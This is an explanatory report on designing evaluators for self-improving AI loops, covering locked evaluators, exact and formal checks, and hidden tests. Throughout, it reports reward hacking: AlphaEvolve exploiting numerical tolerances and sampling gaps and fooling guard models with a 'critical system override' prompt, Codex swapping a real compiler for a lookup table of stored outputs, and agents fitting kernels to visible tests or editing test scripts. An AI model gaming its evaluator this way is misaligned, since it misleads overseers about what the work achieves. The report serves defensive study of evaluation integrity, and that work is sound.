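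An agent would not usefully escape the cap by editing its evaluator. If the test changes along with the agent, a higher score may mean a better agent or an easier test, and the loop provides no way to tell which. The Gödel machine avoids this problem only because it must prove that a new utility function is an improvement under the old one before adopting it. A loop that relies on measured scores has no such proof.

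The objection is partly right, because agents can outgrow a test, or the test can turn out to be faulty, and someone then has to replace it. The engineer can do this between runs, or even during one, as long as the agent under test doesn't control the change. This takes work and slows the loop, but that seems reasonable if it keeps the score meaningful. Zhang and colleagues themselves suggest exploring an unmodifiable part of the Darwin Gödel Machine that could evaluate and halt the rest.

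### An inventory for the bug-fixing agent

The engineer can decide which parts of the bug-fixing agent should stay fixed by asking whether a false output from each part could raise the score. If it could, the agent should not be able to edit that part. If reading the part would also help the agent score without fixing bugs, it should be hidden from the agent as well. The agent can edit the rest.

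| Component | Placement | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts, memory, search and editing tools | Editable | They affect the score only through the repairs |
| Agent's own notes and test runner | Editable | The evaluator ignores them |
| Stopping rule | Editable | The evaluator counts all 50 bugs and treats a missing repair as a failure |
| Procedure that proposes changes | Editable | The evaluator tests every version it produces |
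| Program that runs tools and records calls | Readable but fixed | Detectors rely on its record |
| Budget counter and time limit | Readable but fixed | A low count would buy extra attempts |
| Sandbox settings | Readable but fixed | Without the sandbox, the agent might reach the answers |
| Choice of language model | Readable but fixed | A stronger model would raise the score without a better agent |
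| Scoring formula, archive and choice of parents | Readable but fixed | An edit could promote any version |
| Hidden tests and their detailed results | Invisible | The agent could fit its repairs to them |
| Functions that detect gaming | Invisible | The agent could learn what they miss |
| Correct repairs and later project history | Invisible | The agent could copy them |

The hidden parts of the evaluation must be kept from both the agent while it works and whatever proposes the next version. Otherwise the tests can leak, as they did through the Darwin Gödel Machine's prompt.

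The loop needs two copies of the test runner. The agent can improve its own copy, for example by making it run only the relevant tests, while the evaluator uses a fixed copy to compute the score. If the agent finds a fault in the fixed copy, it should report the fault and leave the patch to the engineer, even if its own patch would be correct.

The scoring formula could also be hidden from the agent, but this can hinder improvement. When Zelikman and colleagues replaced the source code of STOP's scoring function with a plain English description, the model proposed fewer substantial improvements.

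## How far do machine-checkable objectives protect the score?

A locked evaluator can still reward the wrong thing. In the sorting example, an empty list scored 2,000 because the evaluator checked only the order of the numbers. It should also check that the output contains exactly the same numbers as the input. The checks take a fraction of a second for 1,000 numbers, and no empty or shortened list can pass both.

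A *machine-checkable evaluator* tests whether a result is valid by a fixed computation, without human or model judgement. Mathematics suits this approach because some mathematical objects are very hard to find but easy to check. FunSearch and AlphaEvolve both depend on that difference.

### FunSearch and the cap set problem

A *cap set* is a collection of n-digit strings, with each digit 0, 1 or 2, in which no three different strings add up to zero in every position. A sum of 3 or 6 counts as zero. For n = 2, the strings 00, 01, 10 and 11 form a cap set. If 22 is added, it is no longer a cap set, because 00, 11 and 22 add up to 3 in both positions. The problem is to find the largest cap set for each n.

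FunSearch evolves one short function, called `priority`, inside a program that otherwise stays fixed. For n = 8, one round goes as follows.

1. The language model sees some of the best earlier versions of `priority` and writes a new one. The function takes a string and returns a number.
2. The fixed skeleton calls the function on all 3⁸ = 6,561 strings and ranks them from highest to lowest.
3. The skeleton works down the ranking and adds each string to the collection, unless it would complete a forbidden triple.
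4. The fixed `evaluate` function checks the finished collection again. It returns the number of strings, or no score if the collection is invalid.

FunSearch found a cap set of 512 strings, beating the previous record of 496. Any two strings form a forbidden triple with exactly one other string, so a checker only has to confirm, for each of the 512 × 511/2 = 130,816 pairs, that this other string is not in the set. *Measuring AI Progress Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (Wang, Motwani and colleagues, 2026) counts FunSearch's cap sets among the first results on open problems that language models helped to produce.

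A poor `priority` function gives a small cap set but never an invalid one. If the function shared a process with the evaluator, it could still tamper with the scorer and report a size of a million, but the false score would soon be exposed because the program would have to produce a million strings. Anyone can check the 512 strings with their own code, without trusting FunSearch's model or evaluator, and this protects the score better than any restriction on access to the scoring file.

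### AlphaEvolve and the 48 multiplications

FunSearch evolves 10 to 20 lines of code using millions of samples from a language model, while AlphaEvolve can evolve files of several hundred lines using thousands. As with OpenEvolve, the engineer marks the blocks that AlphaEvolve may change, and a database of past programs supplies examples for later prompts. Evaluation can run in stages, so that only programs that pass the tests that need little compute go on to those that need more.

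AlphaEvolve's best-known result is for multiplying 4×4 matrices, which are square tables of 16 numbers. The schoolbook method takes 64 multiplications, and Volker Strassen's 1969 method takes 49. Google DeepMind (2025) announced that AlphaEvolve had found a method that takes 48 for matrices of complex numbers.

The method is a list of 48 products. Each one multiplies a weighted sum of entries from the first matrix by a weighted sum of entries from the second, and each entry of the answer is a weighted sum of the 48 products. Expanding the brackets gives 16 × 16 possible terms for each of the 16 answer entries, so there are 4,096 coefficients to check. In a correct method, 64 specific coefficients equal 1 and the other 4,032 equal 0. If they do, the method works for every pair of matrices, so it doesn't need to be tested on examples.

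Checking the algebra does not show whether the method is useful. Davis (2025) points out in *Some comments on AlphaEvolve* that the method uses complex numbers even when the matrices contain only real numbers, and that one complex multiplication takes three real multiplications. On real matrices the method therefore needs between 50 and 144 real multiplications, more than Strassen's 49.

*Mathematical Exploration and Discovery at Scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) tested AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems. AlphaEvolve slightly improved on the best known result in 23 of them and equalled it in 36, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026). In most of these experiments, it evolved programs that search for a construction within a time limit, such as 100 seconds, and the evaluator scored only the best construction found. But many of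 the problems involve distances, areas or curves, which computers usually handle with rounded numbers and finite samples, and AlphaEvolve repeatedly exploited the resulting inaccuracies.

### Exploiting a tolerance

No one knows whether there is a convex polygon in which every vertex has four other vertices at exactly the same distance from it. The researchers' first evaluator for this problem accepted distances that were equal to within a small tolerance, so AlphaEvolve put many of the points in almost the same place.

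A made-up example shows why this works. If the tolerance is 10⁻⁹, we can take a triangle with sides of length 1 and replace each corner with four vertices on a tiny arc, all within 10⁻¹⁰ of each other. This gives a convex polygon with 12 vertices. From any vertex, the distances to the four vertices at another corner are all about 1 and differ by at most 10⁻¹⁰, so every vertex passes, although the polygon is just a triangle with slightly blunted corners. A stricter tolerance doesn't help, because the clusters can be made smaller too.

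Exact arithmetic closes this gap. The evaluator stores every coordinate as a fraction and compares squared distances, which are also fractions. The points (1, 0) and (1, 1/10¹⁰) have squared distances of 1 and 1 + 1/10²⁰ from (0, 0). These differ, so the evaluator rejects the pair. An evaluator using standard floating-point arithmetic, which keeps about 16 digits, would round the second value to 1 and accept the pair even with a tolerance of zero.

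The drawback is that fractions can't describe every shape. For example, no equilateral triangle in the plane has fractional coordinates at all three corners. Georgiev and colleagues accepted a similar restriction in a problem about points and lines by allowing only points with whole-number coordinates.

For the polygon, they kept rounded numbers but changed the score to divide the error in the distances by the square of the shortest side. In the example above, this multiplies the error by at least 10²⁰, so clustering no longer improves the score. AlphaEvolve then found polygons in which every vertex has three others at the same distance from it, which mathematicians already knew to exist, but none in which every vertex has four.

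*Interval arithmetic* is another repair. It replaces each number with a lower and an upper bound that are certain to contain the true value, and the checker accepts an inequality only if it holds across the whole range. Suppose two spheres of radius 1 must not overlap, so their centres must be at least 2 apart. A distance computed to lie between 2.0000001 and 2.0000003 passes, but one between 1.9999999 and 2.0000001 fails, even though the true distance may be at least 2.

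Interval arithmetic can prove that one number is larger than another, but proving that two computed numbers are exactly equal takes a further argument that an exact solution lies close to the approximate one. Georgiev and colleagues had such an argument for the *kissing problem*, which asks how many equal spheres can touch a central one without overlapping. AlphaEvolve found an arrangement of 593 spheres in 11 dimensions, one more than the previous record, with a total overlap small enough (below roughly 10⁻²⁰) to prove that an exact arrangement exists. In another problem, about spreading points evenly over a sphere, they accepted errors of up to 10⁻⁸ and left the proof to future work, so those constructions are still candidates.

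### Exploiting the gaps between samples

Suppose a curve must never fall below zero between 0 and 1, and the evaluator tests it at 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on. The curve −sin²(10πx) equals zero at every tested point and drops to −1 between them, so it passes. More test points would catch this curve but not one that oscillates faster. A safe evaluator needs a limit on how steep the curve can be. If the slope never exceeds L and the test points are h apart, the curve can fall at most Lh/2 below the tested values, so the evaluator should require every tested value to be at least Lh/2. For this curve, L is about 31.4 and h is 0.1, so every tested value would have to be at least 1.57. They are all zero, so the curve fails.

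One real case concerned the smallest possible share of node triples that form triangles in a network, given the share of node pairs that are linked. In very large networks, this minimum is zero when half the pairs are linked and 22.2% when two thirds are. AlphaEvolve had to supply 100 networks. The evaluator plotted each one as a point, joined the points with straight lines, and rewarded a small area under the lines.

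The true curve bulges above such lines. At 60% of pairs linked, the line between the two values above gives 13.3%, but the true minimum is 14.2%, so AlphaEvolve gets credit for a network that cannot exist. AlphaEvolve chose its points so that the lines cut off as much of the bulge as possible, and its score beat the proven optimum.

The repaired evaluator credits each network only with what can be proved from it. For example, removing links never adds triangles, so a network with two thirds of the possible links and 22.2% of the possible triangles proves that 22.2% is also enough at 60% of the links. This overstates the true minimum, but better-placed networks reduce the excess, and AlphaEvolve then converged on the correct curve. The researchers could recognise the earlier score as false because another mathematician had already solved the problem, but on an open problem they might have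 mistaken it for a discovery.

Conservative scoring can understate a result only slightly. In a three-dimensional version of the moving sofa problem, the aim is to find the largest object that can pass through a corridor with two bends. The evaluator counted only the parts of the object that provably stayed inside the corridor throughout the movement, including between the listed positions. AlphaEvolve's best object has a proven volume of at least 1.81 and an estimated volume of 1.84, compared with an estimated volume of about 1.77 for the best earlier candidate.

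Exact checks are often slow, though, and a loop may have to run thousands of them. *AI as a research partner* (Nagda, Thakurta and Raghavan, 2025) describes a search for *gadgets*, small weighted networks used as components of proofs in complexity theory. AlphaEvolve also rewrote the checking program, making it 10,000 times faster. A mistake in the faster checker could have led it to accept a false gadget, so the researchers checked the final gadgets again with the original brute-force program. Engineers can likewise use a fast evaluator during the search and a slow, exact one before accepting a result.

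### When the evaluator depends on a cheap model

Georgiev and colleagues also gave AlphaEvolve a logic puzzle. Three guards stand in front of three doors that hide $0, $100 and $110. One guard always tells the truth, one always lies, and the third tells the truth only about the first door. The program may ask two yes-or-no questions before opening a door, and its score is its average winnings over all 36 arrangements. Cheap language models played the guards.

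AlphaEvolve soon found questions that guarantee $110 if the guards follow their rules. These questions averaged only $83 because the models playing the guards misunderstood the convoluted wording, and rephrasing them raised the average to $94. Later versions tried to manipulate the guards instead. The winning version, which announced a "critical system override" and told the guard to answer truthfully, earned the full $110.

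The evaluator added up the winnings correctly, but the amounts depended on whether a model followed its instructions, so the score rewarded skill at misleading that model. A similar experiment, in which programs had to guess a hidden mathematical function, had the same weakness. A model that knew the function sometimes gave it away in its answers. Restricting the model to "yes" and "no" stopped these disclosures, but many of its answers were still wrong.

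### Google Cloud's advice

Google Cloud's *Reward hacking prevention*, a page of documentation for AlphaEvolve users, recommends five technical checks.

| Check | What it catches | What gets past it |
|---|---|---|
| Reject programs that use `sys`, `os`, `inspect`, `eval`, `exec`, `getattr` or `setattr` | Common ways to reach the operating system or the scorer's internals | The three lines that replaced the clock in the sorting example; Python's `open`, which reads files |
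| Confirm that code outside the marked block is unchanged | Edits like those in Poudel and colleagues' cache experiments | Faults inside the block; changes made in memory |
| Run the program twice on the same input and compare the outputs | Scores that depend on lucky random numbers | Any trick that works the same way each time |
| Flag programs that finish within microseconds | Stored answers | A stored answer returned after a short delay |
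| Keep the scoring code in a file that the model can't see | Proposals written around a gap in the code | What the proposer infers from its scores; a running candidate that opens the file |

These checks take little effort, and most are worth having, but none replaces a separate process or an exact evaluator. Two of them can also reject legitimate programs. A check that compares outputs from two runs may reject a search program that uses random numbers, unless the evaluator fixes the random seed. A check that flags very short run times may reject a program that finishes in microseconds because it has found the right formula.

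AlphaEvolve found one such formula within a few rounds when it worked on how far a stack of n identical blocks can lean over the edge of a table. The answer is half of 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n block widths. AlphaEvolve's program also subtracted twice the evaluator's tolerance, using the tolerance's name from the scoring code. This adjustment was harmless because it made the stack slightly safer. But a proposer that can read a tolerance can also exploit it, which is a good reason to hide the scoring code.

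The same page warns that AlphaEvolve may ignore a constraint if the penalty for breaking it is too small. If breaking a rule gains 30 points and the penalty is 10, the loop will favour programs that break it. Google Cloud advises raising the penalty substantially, but a safe penalty must exceed the largest possible gain, which the engineer may not know. Google Cloud's *Evaluator implementation patterns* still recommends graded penalties, even for hard constraints, because giving a program partial credit for passing four of five tests guides the search better than marking it as a failure.

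Partial credit is risky when combined with speed. In the sorting example, a routine that sorts seven of the ten lists correctly in 10 milliseconds scores 0.7 × 200/10 = 14, while the best honest routine scores 4. The design in Google Cloud's *Logical architecture of an evaluation harness for AlphaEvolve* avoids this by measuring performance only after a program passes the correctness tests. The engineer can then use partial credit in the visible score to guide the search, but let only fully correct routines win.

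That design also includes error logs in later prompts. The logs help the model fix mistakes, but they can leak hidden tests, as the Darwin Gödel Machine's prompt did.

### What a proof checker certifies

An exact check of a sorted list covers only that list. To show that a routine sorts every list, the engineer needs a proof, which a *proof checker* such as Lean can verify. The proposer writes the theorem and its proof in a formal language. A small core program, the kernel, then checks that each step follows from the axioms and definitions by the permitted rules. Its verdict doesn't depend on whether the proof is long, ugly or written by an unreliable model.

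Lean certifies the statement as written. Suppose the engineer asks for a function `f` and a proof of this:

```lean
theorem ordered (l : List Nat) : (f l).Pairwise (· ≤ ·)
```

The theorem says that for every list `l` of natural numbers, no number in `f l` is larger than a later one. A function that always returns an empty list satisfies it, and Lean would accept the proof. The engineer must also ask for the property that the first evaluator left out:

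```lean
theorem complete (l : List Nat) : (f l).Perm l
```

Two theorems together describe sorting, one proving that the output is in order and the other that it is a rearrangement of the input, but a person had to notice that the first was not enough. Definitions need the same attention. In Lean, for example, subtracting 5 from 3 gives 0 for natural numbers, so a formula copied from a textbook may mean something different.

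The theorem statements and the definitions they use belong outside the editable region. The loop must also reject proofs that add axioms or contain `sorry`, Lean's placeholder for a missing step. The proof covers only the function written in Lean, so if the engineer runs a Python translation of it, the translation could still contain errors.

Georgiev and colleagues used Lean for one result about *Kakeya sets*. In their version, a Kakeya set is a set of points in a finite grid that contains a full line in every direction. The grid has p points along each side, and lines that leave one side re-enter at the opposite one. AlphaEvolve looked for small Kakeya sets. In three dimensions, it found a construction of size p³/4 + 7p²/8 − 1/8 for every prime p that leaves remainder 1 when divided by 4. At p = 5, that is 53 of the 125 points.

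AlphaEvolve had tested its construction only on particular primes. Another Google system, Deep Think, wrote a general proof, and a third, AlphaProof, turned it into a proof that Lean accepted. The four-dimensional argument used more advanced mathematics that AlphaProof could not yet formalise, so the researchers checked it by hand.

Numerical agreement, however close, is weaker evidence than a proof. Wang and colleagues' benchmark accepts some formulas if they match a reference value to 20 decimal digits, or to fewer if the reference is less precise. They describe such matches as high-confidence conjectures. Close matches can be coincidental. For example, e^(π√163) is not a whole number, but it differs from one by less than one part in 10²⁹.

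### Verified and sampled properties

A complete proof of correctness still leaves part of the sorting score unprotected, because the engineer also wants a fast routine. Its speed depends on the machine, the other programs running on it and the lists it has to sort.

| Property of the sorting routine | Best available evidence | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| It sorted these ten lists correctly | Exact check of the outputs | Verified |
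| It sorts every list correctly | Formal proof | Verified, for the property as stated |
| It never exceeds a certain number of comparisons | Formal proof | Verified |
| It takes 50 milliseconds on these lists | Repeated timing on one machine | Sampled |
| It will be fast on next year's lists | Timing on the lists available now | Sampled, and next year's lists may differ |

A loop can still fit its test cases when a property is checked only on samples, as with kernels that are fast only on the configurations tested. A verified property can also be too narrow, as in the scheduling benchmark that accepted incomplete schedules.

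One experiment by Georgiev and colleagues combined the two kinds. In a problem from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, the task is to cover an n × n grid with as few rectangular tiles as possible, leaving exactly one square uncovered in every row and column. The evaluator checked each tiling exactly, but it only sampled the programs' ability to handle different grids, using grids whose side is a perfect square, such as 9 × 9 or 16 × 16. AlphaEvolve's program found the minimum for all such grids, including the 2025 × 2025 grid in the original problem, but its results on other grids were inconsistent.

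An engineer can sometimes replace a sampled property with a verified one, for example by counting comparisons instead of milliseconds. The count is the same on every machine, and tampering with the clock doesn't change it. But it may not track the real goal. A routine with fewer comparisons can run more slowly if it moves data inefficiently, just as AlphaEvolve's 48 multiplications can take more work than Strassen's 49. For practical uses, the sampled result is often the one that matters. Davis lists AlphaEvolve's gains inside Google, including 0.7% better use of data-centre resources and 1% less time to train Gemini. No proof could have established either figure, because both depend on the jobs that Google's computers run.

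## What do hidden tests catch that visible tests miss?

When no exact check covers the whole task, the engineer must rely on tests, and a proposer that can read the tests can fit its program to them. The engineer can measure this fitting by hiding some of the tests. The *visible-hidden gap* is the share of visible tests a program passes minus the share of hidden tests it passes. A sorting routine that passes all ten visible tests and six of ten hidden ones has a gap of 40 percentage points.

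A large gap between visible and hidden test scores can arise without any tampering. One task in SpecBench, the benchmark by Zhao and colleagues, is to build a database that supports the query language SQL. The visible tests check SQL commands one at a time, including JOIN (which combines two tables), GROUP BY (which collects rows into groups) and HAVING (which filters the groups). Agents often write separate code for each command. A hidden test might join a table of employees to a table of departments, group the result by a column from the departments table, and then filter the groups. The grouping code fails because it can't find the columns that the join added. One such database passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones, a gap of 65 percentage points.

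### Thirty programs built from scratch

SpecBench appeared in May 2026 and has 30 tasks. They range from a parser for the JSON data format, with a reference solution of about 1,500 lines, to the core of an operating system, with about 110,000 lines. On average, a task has 59 visible tests, which check single features, and 93 hidden tests, most of which check features in combination. The agent receives a written specification, starter code and the visible tests.

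An outer loop then runs the agent repeatedly, and each run builds on an earlier version of the program. The researchers compared three loops. Linear always continues from the latest version. Autoresearch is similar but keeps the version with the best visible score. AIDE searches a tree of versions and branches from the highest-scoring one.

Visible scores came close to 100% with almost every combination of agent and loop, while hidden scores varied widely. Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.6, had an average gap of 43 to 48 points between the two scores, depending on the loop. Larger programs tended to have larger gaps. The 90th percentile of the gap, which only a tenth of runs exceed, rose by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in the size of the reference solution. The worst gap was 21 points on tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points on tasks over 25,000. However, size explains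 only about a fifth of the variation in the gap.

The most blatant case came from the C compiler task. A compiler translates source code into instructions that a processor can run. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, ran the visible test programs through GCC, an existing compiler, and stored their outputs in a 2,900-line table. The program it wrote in place of a compiler hashed each program it received, looked up the stored output and produced code that printed it. This passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the same run, Codex had written a real compiler of 7,900 lines, which passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. AIDE selected the table over the real compiler because it compared only visible scores.

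Employees of Weco AI, a company that sells research agents, wrote SpecBench. They include its chief executive and chief technology officer, according to the conference page for Jiang's talk *How Autoresearch Is Changing ML Research* (2026). As Weco's documentation explains, its product uses AIDE to optimise code against any metric the customer chooses. The company therefore has a stake in how AIDE compares with the other loops, but the results don't consistently favour AIDE. It had the best hidden scores with Codex and the largest gap with OpenCode, an open-source agent.

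### What longer search does to the gap

Longer searches did not close the gap in SpecBench, as they would have if agents had started with brittle programs and gradually repaired them. The typical gap stayed above zero throughout the search, and for Codex and Claude Code it started small and grew in later rounds. The worst gaps often grew too. The typical gap stayed flatter with Autoresearch than with the other loops, but it did not disappear.

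The same researchers had found a stronger trend in an earlier study, *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* (2026). They ran three models for 100 rounds on two sets of optimisation tasks:

- On 43 KernelBench tasks, the visible score was the speed-up of a single graphics-processor program. The hidden measure was the speed of training a whole AI model with that program built in.
- On ten tasks from ALE-Bench, which involve problems such as scheduling and packing, the visible score came from a small set of test cases and the hidden one from the full private set.

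The researchers counted a result as reward hacking if the visible measure improved and the hidden one did not. This happened in 73.8% of optimisations on KernelBench and 46.8% on ALE-Bench. On KernelBench, the share of tasks with a visible improvement exceeded the share with a real one by 26.4 percentage points after ten rounds and by 57.8 after 100.

The KernelBench figures probably include many legitimate speedups. If a program doubles the speed of an operation that takes up 2% of training time, training still takes 99% as long as before, and ordinary variation in timing could hide the gain. The growth over 100 rounds is also hard to interpret, because a longer search speeds up more of these minor operations. The ALE-Bench figure is easier to interpret because both scores measure the same thing on different cases, so a gain on the visible cases that disappears on the full set is overfitting.

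The researchers also had the model review its own search for signs of gaming. With a 15% chance of a review after each round, the KernelBench rate fell from 78.5% to 61.5%. The rate was 81.6% with a 10% chance and 79.9% with a 20% chance, both slightly higher than with no reviews. It's hard to see why only the middle setting would work, so much of the drop may be luck. When the model reviewed every improvement in the visible score, the KernelBench rate fell to 59.1%, but the ALE-Bench rate rose from 44.1% to 64.8%.

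### A benchmark where hidden tests added little

*EvilGenie*, first released in November 2025, found hidden tests much less useful. It used 154 hard programming-contest problems. For each problem, the researchers withheld a random 30% of the existing tests, up to ten, and left the others in a file that the agent could read and edit. They ran three agents, Codex, Claude Code and Gemini CLI, and checked suspicious submissions by hand.

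Of the 462 submissions, 14 passed all the visible tests but failed at least one hidden test. Only seven of these were gaming. Three were heuristics, meaning shortcuts that work on many inputs but do not solve the general problem, and four were honest attempts that were too slow or missed an unusual case.

The hidden tests also did not single out another seven submissions that the reviewers classed as gaming. Four passed every test, and the other three looked like ordinary failures because they failed some of the visible tests. One of the four had edited the test script but also contained a correct solution. In three further cases, a heuristic by Claude Code passed every test because the problem's tests were poorly spread over the possible inputs.

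A model judge that received the problem statement and the submitted code, but not the tests, did better. On problems whose tests matched their statements, GPT-5 wrongly flagged one submission and missed no known gaming. Over all problems, its false-positive rate was 1%, and it missed two of the twelve cases of gaming (16.7%). Both misses involved a problem with a faulty test. The code had a special rule to satisfy that test, and the rule could look like a genuine mistake to a judge that had not seen the test.

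These rates rest on few cases, and the researchers didn't check every unflagged submission, so the judge may have missed more. Contest solutions are also short, and *EvilGenie* notes that other researchers found judges less reliable on larger codebases, so its results may not hold for something like a 50,000-line compiler.

### The kind of test matters more than the number

The two benchmarks disagree mainly because they built their hidden tests differently. *EvilGenie* drew its hidden tests at random from the same set as the visible ones, while SpecBench wrote hidden tests of a different kind. In the sorting example, where every visible list contains numbers from 0 to 999, the choice would have these effects:

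| Candidate | Ten more lists of the same kind | Lists with negative numbers, and an empty list |
|---|---|---|
| Stores the answers to the visible lists | Fails | Fails |
| Counts how often each value from 0 to 999 occurs | Passes | Fails |
| Sorts properly but crashes on an empty list | Passes | Fails |

More tests of the same kind catch memorisation, because stored answers are useless on a new list. They are much less likely to catch a program that fits the whole family of visible tests. If a program fails on a share f of the lists in that family, the chance that k new lists expose it is 1 − (1 − f)ᵏ. With f = 5% and k = 10, the chance is about 40%. For the routine that counts values, f is zero, so more lists from the same family would never expose it.

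Hidden tests could add little in *EvilGenie*, because memorised answers are easy to spot in the code of a short program. SpecBench's hidden tests exposed missing structure, such as a shared way to keep track of columns in the SQL database. No number of hidden single-feature tests would have revealed that fault.

Security testing gives similar results. In *Security Tests as Executable Specifications for LLM Code Generation* (2026), 5.6% to 18.8% of the programs that passed all visible functional and security tests failed hidden ones. One program meant to validate web addresses passed every visible test but failed on hidden kinds of addresses, including those with many subdomains or a user name before the site's name. In another setting, the programs for all 55 cases had already passed the visible tests, so the feedback loop changed nothing, yet five failed hidden tests.

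Even a thorough test suite can leave out a whole category of inputs. Zhao and colleagues tested a 186,000-line C compiler that Claude Opus 4.6 had written under continuous human supervision. It passes all of the more than 900 programs in GCC's "torture" suite. On SpecBench it passed 97.8% of the visible tests and 83.3% of the hidden ones. Nearly all the difference came from 61 hidden tests that contain invalid programs, such as one that calls a two-argument function with three arguments. A compiler should reject these programs, but this one often accepted them. The torture suite contains only valid programs, so the compiler could pass it without learning to reject invalid ones.

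For the sorting routine, it would make sense to hold back whole categories, such as lists with negative numbers, and not just a random tenth of the lists. This works best while the proposer cannot guess the categories and the loop has not used the hidden scores too often. However, the agent gets no feedback on the withheld categories, so it may never learn to handle them.

Zhao and colleagues added combination tests to the visible suite and left the hidden suite unchanged. The gap between visible and hidden test scores fell from 35 points to 9 on the SQL database. It grew by 25 points on the C compiler, which the researchers attribute to conflicting demands on closely connected code. It barely changed on several other tasks.

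### Gaming or honest mistakes?

SpecBench counts the whole gap as reward hacking, even though honest mistakes can also produce one, as EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* warns. Khalifa and colleagues give examples of two programs that pass the visible tests and fail hidden ones, though only the first is gaming. The first should calculate a certain sum from a list of numbers, but it contains the answers for the two visible lists and returns zero for any other. The second should reduce the numbers in a list until the smallest is 1 and, in sorted order, each exceeds the one before by at most 1, and then return the largest. It sorts the list and limits the steps, but doesn't reduce the smallest number to 1. Every visible list already contains a 1, so the mistake only shows on other lists. Given 5, 6 and 7, for example, the program returns 7 instead of 3.

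Tests that combine features are harder, so even a program written without gaming is more likely to fail them. Suppose each feature of a database works in 95% of its uses, and the visible tests happen to cover only uses that work. If faults are independent, a hidden test query that uses four features succeeds about 81% of the time (0.95⁴). The program would then score 19 points lower on these hidden tests than on the visible ones, even though no gaming took place.

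Several of SpecBench's results fit this explanation. Gaps were larger for weaker models and for larger programs, as expected if they came from mistakes. The researchers inspected the programs and found that deliberate exploits were rare. They describe the separate handling of SQL commands as not deliberate. The human-supervised compiler had a gap of 14.5 points even though nobody had optimised it on SpecBench's visible tests, so that gap can't have come from gaming them.

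Zhao and colleagues reply that the hidden tests add no requirements to the specification, which already requires the program to handle features in combination. Each task also has a reference solution that passes all the tests, so it is possible to pass them all.

A reference solution doesn't prove that the specification states everything the tests require. SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark of real software changes, also has reference solutions, but OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of its tasks are broken. In one task, the prompt's examples had one space at the start of a line and the hidden tests required two, so a model that followed the prompt failed. SpecBench's specifications were written with the hidden tests in mind, which should make such mismatches less common. Its compiler task still depends heavily on a complete specification, because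 a fifth of the hidden tests contain invalid programs, while the visible tests cover ordinary language features.

If the specification is complete, a program that fails hidden tests is defective, but the failure doesn't show that optimising the visible score caused the defect. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) suggests also reporting how much the gap between visible and hidden scores has grown since before optimisation. This distinguishes a visible score that was always too high from one that the search inflated.

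Hidden tests can catch many faulty fixes that visible tests miss. Ahmed, Ganhotra and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Test Overfitting on SWE-bench*, had Claude 3.7 Sonnet fix bugs in real software. 229 fixes passed a generated test before the model had revised them in response to that test, but 50 of these (21.8%) failed the hidden tests. The model then revised the fixes that had not passed. Another 22 now passed the generated test, but 14 of them failed the hidden tests, which raised the overall failure rate to 25.5%. Most of the failures therefore came from fixes that had passed before this revision. The high failure rate among the 22 may partly reflect harder bugs, since the model had failed on all of them at first.

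SpecBench starts from code with empty functions, which can pass few tests of either kind, so subtracting the starting gap would change little. Tracking both scores through a run is more informative. When AIDE replaced the genuine C compiler with the lookup table, the visible score rose from 53% to 97% and the hidden score fell from 43% to zero, which honest mistakes are unlikely to explain. For the SQL database, a final gap of 65 points could come from an agent that improved steadily on both suites but struggled with combinations.

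An engineer can decide whether to deploy the database without knowing why it fails 65% of the hidden tests, but the cause matters for repairing it. Stricter isolation or a rule against hard-coded answers would have stopped the lookup table, but neither would make the database's GROUP BY code find the columns that a join adds.

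## Can a program pass a hidden test by guessing it?

Holding back a whole category of inputs works only if the proposer can't guess the category. If the visible tests use lists of 1,000, 2,000 and 4,000 numbers and the hidden test uses 8,000, a language model could guess 8,000 and write a special case for it without seeing the hidden file. Gallego studied such special cases in loops that tune programs for graphics processors. One program contained a branch for an undisclosed hidden case, whose value came from a public standard. Far more often, programs fitted the visible cases and failed the hidden one.

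### How the experiment worked

These programs are kernels, like those the AI CUDA Engineer wrote. One kernel usually must handle several *configurations*, which are different sizes or settings of the same problem. A kernel for the Fourier transform, which splits a signal into frequencies, might receive a cube of numbers with 32 on each side in one call and 128 in the next. The kernel reads the size when it starts, so it can run different code for each size.

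Gallego used 22 tasks on Apple's M1 Pro chip. *Metal-Sci* (Gallego, 2026) had introduced ten of them, which come from scientific computing, and the other twelve come from cryptography. Each task has three visible configurations and one hidden one. As in the sorting example, the loop keeps a single incumbent and tries one new candidate kernel per round. The evaluator runs each candidate on the three visible configurations and reports to the model whether each output is correct and how close the speed comes to the hardware's limit. The visible score is the geometric mean of the three speeds, or zero if any output is wrong. After the last round, the evaluator runs the final incumbent on the hidden configuration, and the model never receives the result.

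Because the score is a geometric mean, a kernel can raise it by improving only on the configuration where gains are easiest. If a kernel reaches 10%, 20% and 40% of the limit, its score is 20%. Doubling only the first figure raises the score to about 25%, even though the kernel is no faster on the other two configurations.

Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 each worked on the tasks. No prompt asked them to game the score, and the cryptography task descriptions required kernels that work for any setting. Of 65 completed runs, 53 ended with a kernel at least 1.05 times as fast as the starting one on the visible configurations. On the hidden configuration, 37 of those 53 kernels were still correct and at least 1.05 times as fast, while the other 16 (30%) failed at least one of these tests.

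### What went wrong in the failed wins

In nine of the 16 failures, the model had tuned the kernel to the visible configurations. One was the kernel with a fast path for d = 2, the only value in the visible configurations. Its task was sumcheck, a step in some cryptographic proofs that multiplies d tables of numbers entry by entry and adds up the products. Claude Opus 4.7 added the fast path in the fourth round, in this form:

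```c
if (d == 2u) {
    // hand-tuned code with three multiplications per pair of entries
} else {
    // general loop for every other d
}
```

The speed-up was 8.14 on the visible configurations and 0.90, a slowdown, on the hidden one, which had d = 3 and used a different prime for its arithmetic. A speed-up on the hidden configuration was possible, since GPT-5.5's kernel for the same task was 10.1 times as fast on the visible configurations and 4.28 times as fast on the hidden one.

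For the Fourier transform, GPT-5.5 wrote fast routines for cubes with sides of 32, 64 and 128, and a slow textbook method for every other size. The hidden cube had a side of 256, where the slow method needs about 32 times as much arithmetic as the starting kernel. The speed-up was 2.95 on the visible sizes and 0.23 on the hidden one. A guess at the hidden size would probably have included 256, the next number in the series, so it seems more likely that GPT-5.5 was just improving its score on the visible sizes.

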